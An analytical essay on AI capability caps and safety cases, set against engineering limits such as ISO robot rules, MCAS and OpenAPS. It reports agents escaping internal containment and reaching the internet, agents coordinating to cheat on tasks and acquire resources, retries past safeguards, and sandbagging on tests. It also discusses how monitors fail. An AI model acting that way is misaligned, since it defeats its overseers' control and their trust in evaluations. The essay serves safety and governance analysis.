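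| Cap | Who set it | Who could lift it | What pressed on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact limits for robots | ISO | ISO | Demand for faster work | Kept in the 2025 revision |
| OpenAPS ban on automatic boluses | Its developers | Its developers | Users who wanted help at meals | Raised, with new safeguards |
| OpenAPS limits on the basal rate | Its developers | Developers and users | Little, once small boluses were available | Kept as defaults |
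| Movement limit in MCAS | Boeing | Boeing, subject to FAA certification | Poor handling near a stall | Raised without a test of repeated activation; tightened after two crashes |
| DJI's no-fly locks | DJI | DJI | Unlock requests and rivals without locks | Withdrawn |
| Limits on Sedasys patients and staffing | FDA and the manufacturer | FDA | Cost of trained staff on site | Kept until the machine left the market |
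| 60 km/h for automated lane-keeping | UN World Forum | UN World Forum | Governments that wanted motorway speeds | Raised to 130 km/h, mainly on new requirements |
| Human judgment rule for US weapons | Pentagon | Pentagon and president | Jamming and foreign rivals | Under revision since June 2026 |
| Lifetime of scattered mines | Treaty members | Treaty members | Fear of invasion | Kept, but barely tested |
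| Hacking cuts in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Anyone who retrains the model | Rival models and demand for coding skill | Kept at release, though hacking scores more than doubled |
| Japan's 280 PS limit | Japanese carmakers | The same carmakers | Foreign competition | Apparently exceeded, then withdrawn with evidence cited |
| Japan's 180 km/h limiter | Japanese carmakers | The same carmakers | Little, given Japanese speed limits | Kept |
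| 300 km/h for motorcycles | Japanese and European makers | Each maker | Contest for the speed record | Mostly kept |
| Germany's 250 km/h limit | BMW, then Mercedes, Audi and others | Each maker | Porsche and high profit margins | Raised without new evidence, often for a fee |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Anthropic | Anthropic | Rival developers | Withdrawn in favour of a narrower promise |

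## Does the case for engineering caps carry over to AI?

ISO's contact limits protect people from robots because five things are true. Engineers can measure force, and less force causes less pain. An arm cannot fit itself with stronger motors. A slower arm still does useful work, and ISO gains nothing when a factory speeds its robots up. An argument from these limits to AI needs the same five premises:

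1. Somebody can measure the dangerous quantity.
2. Limiting that quantity reduces harm.
3. The system cannot raise or evade its own cap.
4. The system is still useful enough below the cap.
5. Someone who does not profit from lifting the cap can keep it in place.

These conditions apply to each cap separately, not to AI as a whole. A limit on an agent's spending could meet all five even if a limit on its intelligence does not.

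### Measuring the dangerous quantity

A test usually shows the least that an AI model can do, because a model that solves one problem may be able to solve harder ones. But a cap concerns the most the model can do. To show that maximum, testers need tasks that the model fails even when they do everything they can to help it.

Such tasks are becoming scarce. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. Failure on all 38 would have been informative, because a model with even an 8% chance of success on each task would fail all of them only about 4% of the time. Anthropic has the same difficulty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic's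 best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning they no longer show how much better a new model is.

Measuring what a model would try to do is even harder. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

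*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how AI is made. Aircraft engineers build to a precise specification, whereas AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. An inspector therefore cannot look up a model's maximum capabilities in a design document, as they could look up the maximum power of a motor.

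The best reply is to cap something outside the model. A bank can count the euros an agent may transfer, and a network administrator can list the servers it may reach. Premise 1 holds for quantities like these. It holds for a specific skill only while testers still have tasks the model fails, and it doesn't yet hold for general intelligence.

### Whether a limit reduces harm

The best recent evidence for the second premise is METR's review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, most of the protection came from capability limits that Anthropic had not set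 deliberately.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to the idea that danger simply rises with capability. People can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, and even limited systems can be hard to control when companies use them at scale. Suppose a cap reduces the expected damage from each agent by 90%, and this reassures a company enough to run 20 times as many agents. The total expected damage then doubles. A cap on AI should therefore cover the combined activity of a company's agents as well as the activity of each one.

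Misuse is less of a problem for the premise, because different harms need different caps in engineering too. A cap on autonomy won't stop someone from asking a passive model for dangerous advice, just as a limit on a robot's force won't prevent an electric shock.

A more serious weakness is that nobody knows how much tightening a cap reduces harm. Halving the time an agent may work unsupervised might halve the risk, or barely change it. Removing a permission has a more predictable effect, because an agent that cannot send payments cannot send a wrong one.

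### Whether a system can get past its own cap

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called limits on an AI's own faculties "stunting". John Danaher's summary of the book's chapter on the subject for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives slow hardware, less memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom thought stunting posed a dilemma. If developers stunt an AI too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little, it may be clever enough to overcome its handicaps.

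He also doubted that developers could keep an AI ignorant. They might allow it only facts about peptide chemistry, for example, and still fail for several reasons:

- The data might contain circumstantial clues about other subjects.
- Facts from one field might bear on another in ways that people do not yet understand.
- A sufficiently intelligent AI might work a great deal out by reasoning alone.

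The experiment with filtered biology data used models too weak to settle this doubt.

The dilemma is less severe if developers can stunt some abilities and leave others alone. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, asks whether having many separate abilities makes it easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount. Experience so far suggests the answer depends on the ability. Developers could separate knowledge of dangerous biology from other knowledge fairly cleanly, but Moonshot could not separate hacking from programming in the same way.

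Enforced caps face a different problem. A robot's speed monitor fails at random, and the robot does not search for ways around it. An AI agent whose first attempt is blocked may try another approach, because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. If a safeguard misses 1% of forbidden actions, one attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, but 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

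Incidents involving AI agents have already occurred. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with patterns across the industry. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, and in July agents began to hack other companies. The post promotes a book that argues against building superhuman AI, but OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the July incident.

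### Unable or prevented

The distinction between intrinsic and enforced caps has a counterpart in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the two kinds of argument inability and control. These arguments match the two classes of robot in ISO 10218 fairly well.

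| | Inability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting | The system cannot cause the harm while certain measures are in place |
| Closest robot | Class I | Class II |
| What testers examine | The model without restrictions, after extra training on the dangerous task | The model and its safeguards together |
| What can defeat the argument | A more capable model, or better tools around it | The same, or a safeguard that fails |

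Like a Class I rating, an inability argument cannot rely on safeguards. It has to hold even if someone runs the model on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

The comparison is weaker for establishing the most a system can do. A robot arm's motors limit the force it can exert, but a model's abilities depend partly on scaffolding, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task, so testers must argue either that they came close to what an attacker could achieve or that they will notice advances and test again.

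Control arguments depend on safeguards that can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's report, the company overlooked a gap for eleven months in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The gap concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic retroactively lowered its assessment of the protection it had in place.

Most researchers expect inability arguments to stop working. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on them, but that AI systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds if capabilities keep accelerating. Anthropic has already narrowed its own claims. In an earlier risk report, it relied partly on its models' limited ability to reason unseen and to carry out long software tasks. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), it instead claimed that its models were unlikely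 to have strong covert capabilities.

However, these forecasts assume that developers keep making models stronger. A deliberate cap would keep a model at a level where the inability argument still works. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a cap set well below the point of danger, and much less plausible for a safeguard that has to restrain a model that can look for ways around it.

### Tools, services and agents

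In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building "tool AI", which would work out the best course of action and show it to a person, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. He thought that software naturally developed in this direction.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed using many AI systems that each provide a bounded service, such as translation. Together they could do anything a general AI could, including develop new services. A translation system might have superhuman skill and know a great deal about the world, but it would still only translate. Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offered no compelling extra value, and that competition gave people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

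In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with the tool proposal. He argued that a company that lets an AI act will outcompete one that does not, because a tool has to wait for a person. He also argued that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next learns faster than one that only takes what people give it.

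The record of agents in 2026 mostly supports Branwen. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex took over software tasks that last for hours. His second argument has also gained support. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

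Drexler expected a collection of specialised AI services to automate AI research, but companies now use the same general models for research, coding and conversation. He was more accurate about strategic decisions, although that may be changing. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

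None of this shows that people need uncapped agents. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that society might lose surprisingly little by limiting AI to tools, because scientists with powerful narrow AI could still make rapid progress. He concedes that some cures would take longer and that this would be a real loss. He also argues that erring toward waiting is safer, since people can still build more general AI later but may not be able to undo a disaster. The argument is reasonable for society as a whole, but it gives no individual company a reason to sell a slower product.

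A cap on autonomy doesn't have to slow every step, though. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps of one minute each, and a person takes five minutes to approve a step. Approving every step would stretch the job from 100 minutes to 600. If the person approves only the four steps that are hard to reverse, the job takes 120 minutes. Premise 4 fails for a general ban on agents, at least while competitors sell them, but it can hold for limits on particular actions.

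### Who keeps the cap in place

At present, most AI caps are set by the companies that gain from lifting them. Bostrom anticipated part of this problem when he discussed tripwires, which are tests that shut a project down if the AI crosses a boundary. He thought developers might grow impatient if tripwires kept interrupting their progress. Anthropic's decision to withdraw its commitment to pause was more considered than that, but it had a similar result.

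Grace adds that an unconstrained AI may overtake one under capability control as soon as somebody else is less careful. She compares such methods to slowing down research, which helps while people look for a better solution but does not solve the problem. She also suggests this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one or help bring about a more stable situation.

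This is less of a problem for robot makers, because machine safety rules cover every robot sold in a market, including imports. An equivalent rule for AI would also have to cover models that companies use only internally and open-weight models from other countries. Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five today, but legislators could do more to make it true than any of the others.

### Rating a model with its safeguards off

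Even without a new law, a laboratory could borrow ISO's classes almost directly. A model would qualify for the lower class only if it failed a fixed set of dangerous tasks after testers had trained away its refusals, switched off its monitors and given it the best available tools. For any other model, the laboratory would have to state how often each safeguard fails.

Anthropic and OpenAI already do the first half of this by testing versions of their models that they have trained not to refuse. The second half is mostly missing. Aguirre argues that a guarantee should consist of a number for the probability of failure and "a reason to believe that number".

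A Class II robot's safety functions must fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a company would need about three million hours without a failure. A laboratory running 10,000 agents at once could accumulate those hours in 12.5 days, far faster than a robot maker could. But the laboratory would have to restart the count with each new model, and the test would provide little evidence about an agent that behaves well until it finds an opportunity to misbehave.

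A model might also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. This problem does not arise when an inspector measures the force of a robot arm. In its earlier risk report, Anthropic considered whether sandbagging could distort its picture of what its models could do.

### Permissions that a person can reverse

OpenAPS limited insulin to what a patient could offset by eating. An AI laboratory could similarly limit an agent to changes its staff could undo in the time available.

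Suppose an agent edits customer records, someone checks its work every eight hours, and a person needs one minute to restore a record. If the agent may edit 200 records an hour, it could damage 1,600 before anyone looked, and restoring them would take nearly 27 hours. If the company can spare only one eight-hour shift for repairs, it can restore 480 records, so the limit should be 60 an hour.

Programmers already work in a similar way. An agent typically proposes a change, a person or another program reviews it, and version control can restore the old code. Anthropic lists such reviews among its safeguards and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August report. The company does not appear to set each agent's permissions by calculating what staff could repair.

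Whether an action is reversible can change over time. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They had to consider how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, and what would happen to code in products already shipped. Engineers can undo a bad change in the company's files within minutes, but they can't undo an injury that a customer's robot has already caused.

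Some AI actions have no remedy. Nobody can recall a leaked password list or a model's published weights. For such actions, the only cap consistent with the insulin example is zero, unless a person approves first.

### Actions that add up

The original OpenAPS software could set a rate but not order a bolus, so a repeated command did little extra harm. Programmers call a command idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Pay invoice 4417, if it is unpaid" is idempotent. But if a network fault makes an agent carry out "send €1,000" ten times instead of once, the company loses €9,000.

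Laboratories could give agents idempotent commands, which have the same effect whether issued once or many times, wherever possible. For example, an agent managing other agents might be able to order "keep five copies running" but not "start another copy". Payment companies already use idempotent commands to prevent double charges, and AI developers commonly limit spending and requests. No major laboratory seems to have published a general rule against agent actions whose effects accumulate.

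A ban on repetition would protect well against faults and loops, the danger in both the insulin pump and MCAS. It would be weaker against an agent that varies what it does. An agent could send 1,000 slightly different emails or collect a secret in harmless-looking pieces. Several agents could also divide the work. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that groups of agents coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Limits on totals across all of a company's agents would cover more of these cases than a ban on repetition.

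### A new assessment when a limit rises

Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer but kept the system's old safety rating. To avoid the same mistake, an AI laboratory would need to treat its previous safety assessment as void whenever a system gets a new tool or permission, or becomes much more capable.

AI companies are better than Boeing was at updating their safety assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned autonomous actions as very low. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for a similar risk from "very low" to "low", and it now publishes such reports regularly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues for considering a system's capabilities throughout its life, and Clymer and colleagues would require a new assessment whenever a company wants permission to run a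 system for longer.

It is hard to know when the limit on an AI model has risen. Somebody at Boeing decided to raise the limit on MCAS, but a model's capability grows during training without any such decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but changing a threshold between assessments makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed it.

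Reports at fixed intervals have another weakness. The August report covered six months. If progress has doubled in speed, six months now bring as much change as a year did before, so it would be better to tie assessments to gains in capability than to the calendar. Customers have even less warning. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update a model without telling the businesses that built products on it, so those businesses' safety cases may describe a model they no longer use.

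Reassessment also achieves little if the company has no plan for a bad result. Google's second level of instrumental reasoning, for example, concerns a model's ability to undermine human control. The mitigation entry for models that reach this level begins "Future work", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Official permission as the key

Robbins and Wallace proposed that the FAA's approval of a drone flight should carry a code that unlocks the drone for the approved area. A similar code could unlock a model's hacking skills. A hospital that wanted to test its own network might get a digitally signed permit naming the network, the testing company and an end date. The developer's safeguards would check the signature and relax only for that job.

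No official permit quite like this seems to exist for AI yet. Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing, so their permission came from the company. An official permit would spare the developer from judging who is trustworthy and the customer from asking for permission twice, as drone pilots had to.

The proposal for drones was workable in theory because the FAA already controls the airspace and has maps of it. For most risky uses of AI, no agency has a comparable role. A permit for a named network is feasible because the network has an owner who can consent, but it is harder to say who could license general research on viruses. A permit would also limit an AI less tightly than a drone, because people can use a method anywhere once a model has explained it, whereas a drone's permit unlocks only a fixed area. And the owner of an open-weight model can delete the permit check.

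### Power outside the company

The FDA could keep the restrictions on Sedasys whether or not its manufacturer agreed. A law could give an outside body the same power over AI models by requiring companies to get that body's approval before they train, use or release a model above a certain capability level. A company could also encrypt a model's weights so that they load only with two keys, one held by the outside body.

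Laboratories have so far let outsiders examine their work but given them no power over it. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In later reviews, what outsiders could publish depended on the company's terms. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it redacted nothing. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could share its main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions.

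In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last objection is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whose powers come from law.

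METR's reviews are still useful, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how well the evidence supported Anthropic's claims. But a reviewer that can only publish its disagreement does not control whether a cap stays in place. The European Union comes closer to having that control, because its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. That power mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

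Moving the decision to a government also assumes that the government wants the cap. The FDA did not need Sedasys for its own work, but the Pentagon buys AI models and has pressed a supplier to remove its limits. An outside body would have to be independent of both the companies and the parts of government that use AI.
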